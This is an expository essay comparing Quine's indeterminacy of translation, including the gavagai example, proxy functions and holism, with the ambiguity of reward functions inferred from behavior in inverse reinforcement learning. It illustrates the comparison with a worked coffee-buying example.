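# Quine's indeterminacy of translation and the ambiguity of rewards inferred from behavior

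## Inferring meanings and inferring wants from behavior

The indeterminacy of translation is a thesis about meaning that the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) set out most fully in *Word and Object* (1960). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. The two have separate histories but start from much the same problem, in which an observer must use behavior to work out what a speaker means or what an agent wants.

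In what Quine called radical translation, a linguist tries to translate a language that no outsider knows, without a dictionary or an interpreter. She can watch what the speakers do and what goes on around them, and once she has guessed their words for "yes" and "no", she can try sentences on them and note whether they assent. Her task is to write a translation manual, which pairs every sentence of their language with a sentence of her own. Someone inferring rewards from behavior instead watches a person's choices over time and must write down a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the person can take, so that the choices make sense as an attempt to get the highest total.

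Quine argued that incompatible translation manuals would pass every test the linguist could run, and concluded that no single manual is the correct one. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) found that many reward functions fit the same choices, but most did not conclude that no single reward function is the correct one. Whether they should have depends on what it is to want something.

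### Quine's aim

Quine wanted an account of meaning that used only what natural science can observe. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage in which he wrote that knowledge, mind and meaning belong to the same world as everything else and should be studied "in the same empirical spirit that animates natural science". He rejected a picture he called the myth of a museum, in which meanings are the exhibits, words are the labels, and switching languages only changes the labels.

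Quine distrusted the museum because of how people learn to talk. A child can learn only from what other people say and the circumstances in which they say it. In the preface to *Word and Object*, which Pagin (1995) quotes, Quine inferred that there is no justification for comparing meanings except in terms of people's "dispositions to respond overtly to socially observable stimulations". Dispositions cover whatever a speaker would do if prompted, so this evidence includes answers to questions that no linguist will ever ask. He later wrote that there is nothing in meaning "beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior in observable circumstances", a line cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. Yet he argued that conflicting translation manuals could fit all of this evidence. His usual example was an invented native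 word, "gavagai", that fits rabbits and undetached parts of rabbits equally well.

### A reward function for a cup of coffee

To describe the second observer's problem, we need a few more terms, which we can introduce with an example. Each weekday, a woman on her way to work reaches a corner where a kiosk sells coffee. She can buy a cup there or walk on to a café that opens on time four mornings in five.

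The *environment* is this set-up without her tastes. It consists of the states she can be in (at the corner, at the open café, at its locked door, back on her way to work), the actions open to her in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. Walking on leads to the open café with probability 0.8 and to the locked door with probability 0.2. Her *policy* is her set of dispositions to act, given by the probability that she takes each action in each state. Like Quine's dispositions to assent, it covers situations that may never come up. Her *reward function* assigns a number to each step. Suppose buying at the kiosk is worth 3 to her, drinking coffee at the café is worth 5, and every other step is worth 0.

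Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor, written β and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the notation of Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and of the matching methods in economics, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

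r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The kiosk is worth 3 to the woman at the corner. With β at 0.9, walking on is worth 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 3.6, so she walks on. If she were less patient, with β at 0.5, walking on would be worth 2 and she would stop at the kiosk.

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a good policy, while *inverse* reinforcement learning goes from observed behavior to a reward function. The observer knows the environment, sees the woman walk on every morning, and tries to infer what reward function she is pursuing. Suppose the observer assumes that she chooses as well as possible, sets β at 0.9 and leaves the zeros unchanged. The observer can then conclude only that 0.72 times the café reward is at least as great as the kiosk reward. Café and kiosk rewards of 5 and 3 satisfy this inequality. So do 5 and −10, for a woman who loathes the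 kiosk's coffee, and −1 and −2, for a woman who dislikes both and is avoiding the worse one. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it.

Real people are less regular than this, which is why a policy consists of probabilities. An agent who strictly maximizes has, ties aside, a single best action in every state, so maximizing alone can't explain why the woman occasionally stops at the kiosk. Economists usually suppose that she always does what is best for her, given passing moods and circumstances that the observer cannot see. Work in IRL often assumes that the agent likes variety in its own behavior. Rawat and Rust show that, on the standard assumption about how the unseen factors vary, both explanations lead to the same formula, so no record of her mornings could show which is right. In this formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's expected discounted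 total and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ at 1, and totals of 3.6 for walking on and 3 for stopping, she walks on about 65 percent of the time.

### Where the problem came from

Engineers use IRL when they cannot write down the reward. Chess is easy, since a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but nobody knows the right numbers for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there inferred from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and used the result to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Biologists have used the same methods to study what animals want.

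The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They found a large set of such functions for every policy, called this "degeneracy", and treated it as a key issue. Economists had encountered the difficulty earlier. According to Rawat and Rust, papers from 1993 and 1994 proved that choices alone do not determine an agent's preferences, beliefs and discount factor.

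The most extreme member of the set is the reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers have known this since they first formulated the problem, and that in the standard setting, where the number of steps is infinite, the same is true of any constant reward. Watching the agent in more environments does not rule out this reward function, because an agent who wants nothing may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with strong wants would.

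Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to prefer, among the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed policy does much better than its rivals. This rule selects a reward function but gives no reason to think it is the agent's own. The noisy model does rule out a reward of zero everywhere in the woman's case, because an agent with that reward would split her mornings evenly between kiosk and café. It cannot rule out other wrong reward functions produced by potential shaping, which moves reward between steps so that the changes cancel and every choice stays the same. Even more reward functions fit if the observer must also guess the woman's planner, meaning the way she gets from wants to actions, mistakes included. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this last ambiguity remains no matter how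 many environments the observer sees the policy in.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Both observers, then, have evidence that fits more than one answer. This can describe two different problems, which the philosopher Christian List distinguishes in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002). Observations *underdetermine* a theory when they are consistent with it but do not imply it, so that they are also consistent with some incompatible rival. Underdetermination is a logical relation, and it leaves open whether one of the rivals is true. *Indeterminacy* is a stronger, metaphysical condition in which the observations underdetermine each of the rivals and no independent fact makes one of them right.

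The breakfast of a Roman baker on a particular morning in the year 50 is a plain case of underdetermination. The surviving evidence fits bread and olives as well as bread and cheese, and nobody will ever find out what the baker ate. Still, the baker either ate something or didn't, and a guess about it is right or wrong.

The number of Lady Macbeth's children is indeterminate rather than unknown. In Shakespeare's play she speaks of having nursed a child, but the text gives no count and is consistent with her having had one child or three. No lost document could settle the number, because she has no life outside the play for it to record.

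According to *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995), Quine claims that there are no foreign meanings to find, rather than that they are hard to find or that finite inquirers never have enough evidence. Rival translation manuals, however many a philosopher constructs, show only that the evidence leaves the matter open. To reach his conclusion, Quine also needs the premise that the full evidence is all there is to meaning, as the text is all there is to Lady Macbeth. Pagin accordingly reads him as arguing from a premise about knowledge to a conclusion in metaphysics. A critic can accept all the rival manuals and still reject the premise.

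### The true reward

Papers on IRL usually assume that the agent has a true reward function and ask how much of it an observer could recover. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) randomly generated a table of rewards and the probabilities that govern the environment, and held both fixed. They computed the best policy for that table, then had a program search for a reward table that would account for the policy. The program found a table whose best policy was close to the original policy. It had complete information about the policy and the environment, and in that respect its position resembled that of Quine's linguist at the end of all possible inquiry.

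Other work builds the same assumption into its definitions. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game between a human and a robot in which the human's reward function scores both players, but the robot does not initially know that function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how much ambiguity each common model of behavior leaves. They want to know when IRL can recover a person's "(true) preferences and intentions".

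In a simulation, it is harmless to suppose that the agent has a true reward function, because the experimenters stored its table of rewards before it took a step. Another table may fit the behavior equally well, but it is not the one they stored. The ambiguity is therefore a case of underdetermination by assumption, because the setup guarantees that there is a true table even when the behavior doesn't identify it.

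Nobody stored a reward table for the woman at the corner. Something in her brain may play the same role, or she may have only habits and passing inclinations that many tables summarize equally well. The theorems of IRL describe which reward functions fit a policy. They hold whether or not one of those functions is hers, so we can't use them to decide between these possibilities.

Skalse and Abate point out that when engineers use IRL to copy a skill, the inferred preferences need not match the demonstrator's intentions as long as they help with the copying. A match matters when the aim is to understand what someone wants, which is Skalse and Abate's main focus, or to act on that person's behalf.

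Few writers seem to have compared Quine's argument with the ambiguity of inferred rewards. The closest precedent appears to be List's paper, which develops a parallel between translating and comparing one person's utility with another's, an idea Donald Davidson had hinted at. In work on AI, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use Quine's "gavagai" example to ask whether people and machines share concepts. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) briefly restates Quine's thesis as the claim that what lies behind observations can't be identified from them. Neither paper applies the thesis to inferred rewards.

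Several reward functions fit the woman's behavior with her coffee, and there are three views about whether one of them is really hers. The first is that once all her dispositions to act are given, no further fact makes one of them hers, just as no fact settles how many children Lady Macbeth had. The second is that facts about her mind, such as how her brain arrives at a choice, make one of them right even if no choice would ever reveal it. The third is that what is true of her is whatever holds under every reward function that fits, and the remaining differences are only differences of notation. Amin and Singh take this third view of one small difference. They treat whether an agent's rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as a question about units, like the choice between dollars and cents.

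## The gavagai argument and the inscrutability of reference

The view that nothing beyond behavior makes one account right is modeled on Quine's argument about translation, which begins with what a translator can observe. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) allowed the linguist to use the forces she sees acting on the surfaces of the speakers' bodies and the speakers' observable behavior, including speech. He admitted that nobody translates under quite these conditions, since even in remote places a traveler can recruit a chain of interpreters of some sort. But an interpreter would only give the linguist translations that somebody else had already had to work out.

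### From a rabbit to "Gavagai"

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. The capital letters indicate that she is translating a one-word sentence, which a speaker can affirm or deny, and not yet a word that stands for a kind of thing.

She will not learn much more just by listening. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit volunteers only one of them at a time, so a record of volunteered remarks links each sentence to a separate set of occasions. She cannot tell from the record whether the speaker would also have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". To find out, she has to ask him the sentences as questions, in circumstances she chooses, and see whether he agrees.

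First she has to recognize agreement. Gestures can mislead, and Quine remarks that Turkish gestures are nearly the reverse of American ones. Suppose the speaker keeps answering her questions with "Evet" or "Yok", and she suspects that these mean "yes" and "no" but can't tell which is which. She can repeat his own remarks back to him, since people mostly agree with what they have just said, and note which word he answers with. She can also reply to his remarks with one word and then the other, and see which leaves him calmer. Neither experiment is conclusive, but they give her a working hypothesis, which she will drop if everything she builds on it goes badly.

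Taking "Evet" to mean "yes", the linguist asks "Gavagai?" when there are rabbits about and when there are none, including in front of other animals and other white things. A real linguist would ask once or twice and settle on "Rabbit", because she would expect people in rabbit country to have a short expression for rabbits. Quine knew this, but he made his linguist unnaturally cautious to see how much of the translation comes from the evidence and how much from her expectations.

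### Stimulus meaning

The linguist can learn about "Gavagai" from a speaker's answer only if what he has just seen affected that answer. Quine contrasts this with a sentence saying that someone is away tracking a giraffe. A speaker who believes it will assent all day, whatever passes in front of him, so his assent in the presence of a rabbit has nothing to do with rabbits. The linguist can check whether what he sees matters by asking the question, presenting something new, and asking again. If the answer reverses, what she presented prompted the change.

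Quine put this before-and-after test into his definition. Take any sentence S and any speaker. A stimulation s is part of the *affirmative stimulus meaning* that S has for this speaker exactly when the following holds for some stimulation s′:

if we presented s′ and asked S, and then presented s and repeated the question, his first answer would be dissent and his second would be assent.

For "Gavagai", s′ might be a view of empty grass and s the same view with a rabbit in it. Exchanging "assent" and "dissent" gives the *negative stimulus meaning*, and the stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the two. Both members are necessary because neither determines the other. For example, a poor glimpse may prompt no answer and so belong to neither. The definition also needs a date, because speakers' habits change, and a limit in seconds on how long a stimulation may last. Quine called this limit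 the modulus.

A stimulation of the eye is a pattern of light falling on it over a short period, and the other senses have their equivalents. Quine insisted that these patterns, not rabbits, prompt the answer. A good enough fake rabbit would produce the same pattern as a real one and prompt the same "Evet", while a real rabbit in bad light might not. He described stimulation at the surface of the body because he wanted to study the usage that speakers learn from one another and can correct in one another. The nerve pathways that produce this usage in a particular person were irrelevant to him.

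The word "would" in the definition makes stimulus meaning a matter of dispositions, just as something is soluble if it would dissolve in water, even if it never gets wet. A record of actual answers would leave out real differences. For example, no one will meet a unicorn or a goblin, but some patterns of light would prompt a "yes" to "Unicorn?" and not to "Goblin?".

Quine gives a more everyday example, an American five-cent coin with an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other. A boy who has just learned about these coins and an expert both believe that every Indian nickel is a buffalo nickel. If they are shown a trick coin with the Indian on the front and something else on the back, the boy may conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert will call the coin a fraud. If no one ever makes such a coin, the two may give the same answers all their lives, but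 their dispositions still differ. "Indian nickel" and "buffalo nickel" therefore have different stimulus meanings for the boy but not for the expert.

If the linguist still can't choose between translations when she has all such answers, the reason is not that she asked too few questions.

### What speakers already know

Even so, the stimulus meanings of "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" will not match exactly. A speaker who saw rabbits in a field ten minutes ago may say "Evet" to "Gavagai" when he sees only a movement in the grass, while the linguist, who saw nothing earlier, would not assent to "Rabbit". Quine called such background knowledge collateral information. The linguist can filter out what only one speaker knows by asking other people at other times.

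Knowledge that the whole community shares is harder to separate from the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a local fly, recognizable at a distance, keeps company with rabbits. Every speaker knows this and assents to "Gavagai?" on seeing the fly near a dim shape. We could say that the sentence means "Rabbit" and that speakers also know something about flies, or that its meaning shifted to take in the fly as people learned about it. Quine held that neither an experiment nor a complete history of how the speakers came to talk as they do could decide between these descriptions. He granted that the speakers' dispositions include worldly knowledge, but said they contain it "in a solution which there is no precipitating".

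The linguist therefore accepts a close match instead of an exact one, and how close she can get depends on the sentence. People need little background knowledge to judge "Red" and only somewhat more to judge "Rabbit". They need far more for "Bachelor", because a face prompts assent only from somebody who knows whose face it is, and two people with different friends will differ about nearly every face. Quine called a sentence an *observation sentence* if speakers need a fresh prompt each time they judge it and its stimulus meaning varies little from speaker to speaker. "Red" and "Rabbit" qualify, and "The tide is out" qualifies more loosely. Scientists fall back on observation sentences when colleagues doubt their claims, because well-placed observers agree about such sentences. Quine thought that stimulus meaning was a reasonable version of the ordinary notion of meaning only for observation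 sentences.

### Five candidates for one word

"Gavagai" is an observation sentence, so it is about as easy to translate as anything in the language. Suppose that the linguist has done the job perfectly and that its stimulus meaning agrees with that of "Rabbit" as closely as anyone could ask. Quine then asked what she has learned about the *word* "gavagai". It might apply to, or name, any of these:

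- rabbits
- rabbit stages, which are brief segments of a rabbit's life
- undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear or a foot still on the animal
- the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object that consists of every rabbit there is
- rabbithood, the universal that recurs wherever there is a rabbit

Whenever a speaker sees a rabbit, he also sees a stage of a rabbit, an undetached part of one and a portion of the fusion of all rabbits, and an instance of rabbithood is present. The same stimulations therefore prompt "Evet" on all five readings. The readings differ even in grammatical type, since "gavagai" is a general term, true of many things, on the first three and the name of one thing on the last two. A linguist who translates it as "rabbit" assumes that the speakers, like her, have a short word for the whole animal and none for its stages or parts.

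We can still translate the sentence "Gavagai" without difficulty. It means that a rabbit is there, and it could mean this even if no word in the language corresponded to our word "rabbit". Similarly, we can translate "for the sake of" into a language that has no word for "sake".

Pointing can't settle which reading is correct, because it only directs the speaker to a stimulation, and no stimulation distinguishes between the readings. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it, a part of it, part of the fusion of all rabbits, and a place where rabbithood appears. The same is true of pointing only to the rabbit's ear.

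Pointing twice and asking a question doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to either. Suppose the linguist touches a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If gavagais are rabbits, the answer should be yes, and if they are rabbit parts, it should be no. But she must ask in the speaker's language, so she must already know which of its expressions means "is the same as". That expression belongs with the counterparts of English plurals, articles, pronouns and number words, which speakers use to distinguish one object from another. None of these is an observation sentence that she could match to stimulations on its own, so she has to guess at the whole group together, along with what "gavagai" refers to.

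Quine considered the objection that even an animal without language can show that it takes two things to be the same. He agreed that it can show that it finds them similar, since an animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus will respond to others like it. But the linguist is asking about numerical identity, whether someone who points twice is pointing at one object or two, and even a perfect likeness between what a speaker sees each time doesn't settle that.

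### Two translators and one informant

Suppose speakers of the language say "tolu" between pointing once and pointing again. Two translators, Ruth and Paul, have each written a translation manual. In Ruth's, "gavagai" means "rabbit" and "tolu" means "is the same as". In Paul's, "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" and "tolu" means "belongs to the same animal as". They take an informant to a field with a brown rabbit and a gray one, and ask "Is this gavagai tolu that gavagai?" while pointing twice.

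| Where they point | What Ruth takes herself to ask | What Paul takes himself to ask | Answer that both predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brown rabbit's ear, then its foot | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? | Evet |
| The brown rabbit's ear, then the gray rabbit's ear | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? | Yok |
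| The brown rabbit's ear in the morning, then its tail in the evening | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? | Evet |

If Paul had kept "is the same as" for "tolu", he would have predicted "Yok" in the first case, because an ear is not a foot, and the informant's "Evet" would have proved him wrong. He avoids this by changing two entries at once. With both animals in view, the informant also agrees that there are two gavagais, although the field contains many rabbit parts. Paul therefore takes number words in such sentences to count the animals the parts belong to. Quine described such changes as "compensatorily juggling" the translation of identity and the words that go with it.

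The informant's answers test Ruth's whole manual against Paul's, never the entry for "gavagai" by itself. The observer of the woman and her coffee has a similar freedom, because he can offset a different guess about what she wants with a different guess about how her wants lead to actions.

Living with the speakers and learning the language as they did would not help the linguist either. She could then question herself, and might find that two of their expressions always prompt the same answer from her. But two expressions can prompt the same answers whether they apply to men, stages of men or parts of men. In Quine's example, a visiting Martian can establish that "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" get the same answers from any one English speaker and still not know what sort of object either term is true of.

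Ruth and Paul agree that the sentence "Gavagai" means that a rabbit is there, and disagree only about which objects the word "gavagai" refers to. Quine claims that nothing in the evidence favors either answer, a claim known as the inscrutability of reference. It is weaker than holophrastic indeterminacy, which concerns the meaning of whole sentences.

### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

So far Paul has had to explain only "gavagai", "tolu" and a few number words, but speakers also combine "gavagai" with many other words. In *Identity and Predication* (1975), the British philosopher Gareth Evans argued that these combinations would show Paul's manual to be wrong. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, presents the objection as a problem about what the word "white" can apply to if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts.

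Suppose "white" applies to all and only white things. Then the white foot of a brown rabbit is both white and a gavagai, so Paul must predict that speakers will agree to "white gavagai" when they see the rabbit, but they won't. Suppose instead that "white" applies to the parts of white rabbits. This works for rabbits but not for white houses. Paul might then let "white" apply to any part of any white thing. But a white foot is itself a white thing, so its parts count as white, and Paul again wrongly predicts that speakers will agree to "white gavagai" when they see the brown rabbit.

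The American philosopher Jerry Fodor added a simpler case. If the language also has a word for ears, Paul will presumably say that it applies to parts of ears. Any part of a rabbit's ear is also a part of a rabbit, so his manual implies that something is both a gavagai and an ear, and no speaker would assent to that.

Rabbit stages face a parallel problem with tense, since a momentary stage that is now sitting still was never running. Williams thinks the stage translator can solve this problem by taking "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" to be true when a present stage is sitting still and an earlier stage of the same rabbit was running. A hutch that held one rabbit all Tuesday also held endlessly many stages, but the translator can get the right count by counting stages of the same rabbit as one, just as Paul counted animals.

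Williams proposes that "white", when applied to parts, depends on the topic of conversation. When the topic is rabbits, a part counts as white if all the parts of its rabbit together make up something with a white surface. When the topic is ears, the parts of the same ear matter instead. The brown rabbit's white foot is then no longer a white gavagai. Fodor's case is harder to handle this way. Suppose someone tugs at a rabbit's ear and says, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit". We would take the remark for a pun, but on Paul's manual it may simply be true.

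Williams concludes that the case for inscrutability looks strong for the choice between whole rabbits and their stages, and weaker for parts. This verdict seems fair, though it covers less than Quine claimed. Williams supplied working rules for a fragment of English and does not believe that anyone could prove the rival schemes equivalent sentence by sentence. Evans tested particular proposals and did not claim to have shown that every one must fail. The gavagai argument therefore depends on the unproven assumption that the translator can always find another adjustment.

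### Proxy functions

In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine applied the proxy function, a device he had first used for numbers, to ordinary objects. Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, quotes Quine's later definition of a proxy function f as an explicit one-to-one transformation defined over all the objects that we take there to be. It assigns each object x a proxy, f(x), and no two objects share a proxy. We then reinterpret every name as referring to the proxy of the object it used to refer to, and every predicate as true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of.

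Reynolds borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Kirk in which f takes London to Mount Everest, Everest to the Moon and the Moon to London. For simplicity, suppose that nothing else exists, that the language has three names and two predicates, and that it is foggy in London and nowhere else. The Moon is older than Everest, and Everest is older than London.

| Expression | What it stands for, or is true of, as usual | After reinterpretation |
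|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Everest |
| "Everest" | Everest | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | London |
| "is foggy" | London | Everest |
| "is older than" | the Moon and Everest; the Moon and London; Everest and London | London and the Moon; London and Everest; the Moon and Everest |

In "London is foggy", the name now stands for Everest and the predicate is now true of Everest, so the sentence is still true. "The Moon is foggy" is now about London, and "is foggy" is no longer true of London, so the sentence is still false. "Everest is older than London" is now about the Moon and Everest, in that order, and "is older than" is now true of that pair, so the sentence is still true. The five expressions form twelve simple sentences, and all twelve keep their truth values. So do the longer sentences that we can build from them with "not", "and", "something" and "everything".

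When the fog lifts, "London is foggy" becomes false on both readings. On the new reading, the predicate means "is the proxy of something foggy", and Everest no longer fits that description once London clears. The two readings therefore still agree in truth value as situations change, as they must for speakers to keep giving the same answers.

"Same" needs no adjustment here because no two objects share a proxy. Two names therefore stand for one object after the change exactly when they did before it. Paul's manual lacked this advantage, because a rabbit has many parts and a one-to-one function can assign it only one proxy. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, suggests that this is why Quine almost entirely replaced the rabbit parts with proxy functions, which are immune to Evans's and Fodor's objections.

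The proxies can also be as strange as one likes. A favorite choice is an object's cosmic complement, the whole physical universe apart from that object. Then "this rabbit" stands for everything except the rabbit, "is furry" is true of the complements of furry things, and speakers' answers stay the same. Quine concluded that the objects of a theory can change "as drastically as you please" while the sentences keep their links to sensory stimulation and to one another.

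### Does the proxy argument prove its point?

Two critics have tried to show that these links do not all survive. Reynolds considers a reinterpretation on which "London" stands for f(London), so "London is foggy" becomes "f(London) is the proxy of something foggy". In the example, f(London) is Mount Everest, and a translator receives powerful but misleading evidence that Mount Everest does not exist. She will still assent to "London is foggy" when she sees the fog, but not to the proxy version, because she now thinks that "f(London)" stands for nothing. By Quine's test, the two sentences therefore differ in stimulus meaning, even though they never differ in truth value.

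A defender of Quine might choose numbers as proxies, since no observation seems able to show that the number 1 does not exist. But Quine held that experience could, in the last resort, lead us to revise mathematics. Reynolds adds that the conclusion would also be weaker. Instead of possibly standing for anything, "London" would stand for either London or something whose existence no experience could give us reason to doubt. A better repair is to define f(London) as Everest if Everest exists, and as London if it does not. A translator who stops believing that Everest exists will then still assent to both sentences.

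Reynolds calls this repair promising and turns to a second complaint, about inference. From "London is foggy" people conclude that something is London and that something is foggy. From the proxy version they can also conclude that something is the proxy of London. Quine counts the logical connections between sentences as part of his evidence, and here they do not match. One reply, which Reynolds credits to Alexander George, is that the extra conclusions would appear even if f assigned every object to itself. In that case no word's reference would have changed, so the mismatch can't be evidence about reference.

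Reynolds accepts the point but thinks it still defeats Quine's argument. Quine reasoned that all evidence about what words refer to is evidence about how to translate sentences, so schemes that fit the evidence about sentences equally well must also fit the evidence about reference equally well. George's reply separates the two kinds of evidence, which is hard to reconcile with Quine's view that whole sentences are the smallest units of language directly connected to experience. If Reynolds is right, the proxy argument does not give someone who believes in determinate reference sufficient reason to give up that belief, though he has not shown that any particular word has a determinate reference.

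Nimtz tries to reach that stronger result from Quine's own starting point, that only the use of language fixes what words refer to. He argues that use includes more than whether sentences are true or false in various situations. A change in the weather will stop someone from saying "It's raining", but no comparable change will stop them from saying "Tigers are carnivores". Some utterances therefore depend on the speaker's surroundings, often on one region of them. A hiker who shouts "A tiger!" is reacting to the moving, striped region in front of him. Nimtz holds that a correct interpretation must have the word "tiger" refer to something in that region.

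That requirement rules out numbers, which have no location, and cosmic complements, which occupy all of space except where the object is. Nimtz adds two more requirements. A word should apply to things of one kind, so "tiger" can't stand for a whisker at one time and the tip of a nose at another. And if a thing can have effects, its proxy must be able to have effects too, which rules out a tiger's center of gravity. Few proxies meet all these requirements. Nimtz can think of two, an animal's surface and its texture, and concludes that the reference of "tiger" is at worst indeterminate between tigers, their surfaces and their textures.

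Quine would probably have objected to the step from regions to reference. He could agree that a certain patch of the scene prompts the hiker's shout, because that is a fact about the sentence "A tiger!" and its stimulus meaning. In a passage that Nimtz quotes, Quine says that after the switch to proxies "the same old observation sentences" would go with the same patches of the visual scene as before. But a conclusion about what the word "tiger" refers to also requires the principle that a word in such a sentence stands for something located where the prompting comes from. The principle is plausible, and many theories of reference contain some version of it. But it concerns how words relate to things, and Quine could reject it without contradicting any pattern of assent and dissent.

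A requirement that words stand for something nearby, or for something that causes people to use them, would rule out the extravagant proxies. It would not by itself tell a translator whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage", because the alternatives Quine began with are all close to the rabbit. Williams points out that whatever is causally related to a rabbit is typically related in the same way to its stages and its undetached parts, if there are such things.

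## Holism and Quine's claim that there is no fact of the matter

Ruth and Paul disagree about what the word "gavagai" refers to, but they agree that the sentence "Gavagai" reports a rabbit. Quine came to think that the example had received too much attention. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, Quine (1970) wrote that readers thought it was the basis for his doctrine and hoped to cast doubt on the doctrine by resolving the example. He thought it illustrated only the inscrutability of reference. The case for holophrastic indeterminacy, on which correct translation manuals can disagree about what whole sentences say, starts from how sentences depend on one another for their evidence.

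### Sentences that face the evidence together

Suppose a cook says that the water in a pan is at 100 degrees Celsius, and a thermometer then reads 96. She can take back what she said, or she can conclude that the thermometer is faulty or that its tip is out of the water. The reading conflicts with her beliefs about the water and the thermometer taken together, but it doesn't determine which belief she should give up.

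*Holism* is the view that most sentences, like the cook's, imply something about what anyone will experience only when combined with other sentences. Peter Hylton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, calls holism not very controversial, since even Rudolf Carnap, whose philosophy Quine attacked, accepted it. Quine drew more from it than Carnap did. He argued that because observation almost never settles a single claim by itself, what we accept always depends partly on the simplicity and usefulness of the whole theory.

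If holism is right, stimulus meaning is a poor guide to what most sentences mean. It works for "Gavagai" because a glimpse of a rabbit can change a speaker's answer. But nothing a physicist could see in the next few seconds is likely to change her answer to "Neutrinos lack mass", one of Quine's examples. That sentence's role in physics depends on its connections with other sentences, and its stimulus meaning is nearly empty. English speakers assent to both "There have been black dogs" and "2 + 2 = 4" whatever we show them, so the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning. A linguist who went by stimulus meaning alone could translate a foreign truth of arithmetic as "There have been black dogs".

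Quine considered two ways to sharpen the test. One was to let a stimulation last a month, so that more stimulations would change a speaker's answer. But in a month the speaker might revise his theories unpredictably, and some people would say that the meanings of his words had changed. The philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson suggested the other way. They proposed that two sentences mean the same if, whatever we assume about the truth of other sentences, the same experiences confirm both and the same experiences disconfirm both. Quine replied that confirming a sentence S₁ on an assumption S amounts to confirming "If S, then S₁". If S₁ and S₂ have the same stimulus meaning, so do "If S, then S₁" and "If S, then S₂". The new test is therefore no stricter than the old one, and it would not help a translator anyway, because the assumption S belongs to only one of the two languages.

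### Analytical hypotheses

By Quine's count, a linguist who relies on queries and stimulus meanings can do four things:

- translate observation sentences, with the uncertainty of any inductive conclusion
- translate "not", "and" and "or", which affect assent in regular ways (adding "not" to a sentence, for example, turns assent into dissent)
- recognize the sentences that speakers accept, or reject, whatever she shows them, without yet knowing what they mean
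- find out whether two sentences like "Bachelor" have the same stimulus meaning for a speaker, again without translating either

If she becomes bilingual, she can also translate "Bachelor" and every other sentence that needs a fresh prompt each time.

To go further she needs *analytical hypotheses*. She cuts what she hears into short recurring pieces, treats these as words, and guesses an English word or construction for each, with rules about context and word order. Her guesses have to reproduce the translations she already has. They should also turn sentences that native speakers never give up into English sentences that English speakers never give up. The finished manual translates all of the language's infinitely many sentences into English, but she can't check most of these translations independently. Quine wrote that analytical hypotheses "exceed anything implicit in any native's dispositions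 to speech behavior". The unchecked translations cause her no trouble in practice, but this isn't evidence for them, because they couldn't have caused any.

Even the rules for a good manual leave the linguist some latitude. Suppose a whole community holds a belief that nothing they see could make them doubt, and her simplest manual translates it as "All rabbits are men reincarnate". English speakers don't treat that sentence as beyond doubt, so the translation breaks a rule. She may keep it if every alternative would make the manual much more complicated.

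Quine contrasted this with the case of islanders who are said to speak of pelicans as their half-brothers. However we translate their word, they have a short sentence that they assent to on seeing either a half-brother or a pelican, and English has no such sentence. This difference shows up in stimulus meanings and does not depend on a translator's guesses.

A guess about the sentence "Gavagai" can be wrong, since its stimulus meaning either roughly matches that of "Rabbit" or doesn't. Quine held that for a typical analytical hypothesis there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". Two manuals might fit every disposition to speak and still give contradictory translations of a sentence, as long as no stimulation would prompt assent to either translation. Quine gave no real example of such a pair, because producing one would mean translating an entire language twice.

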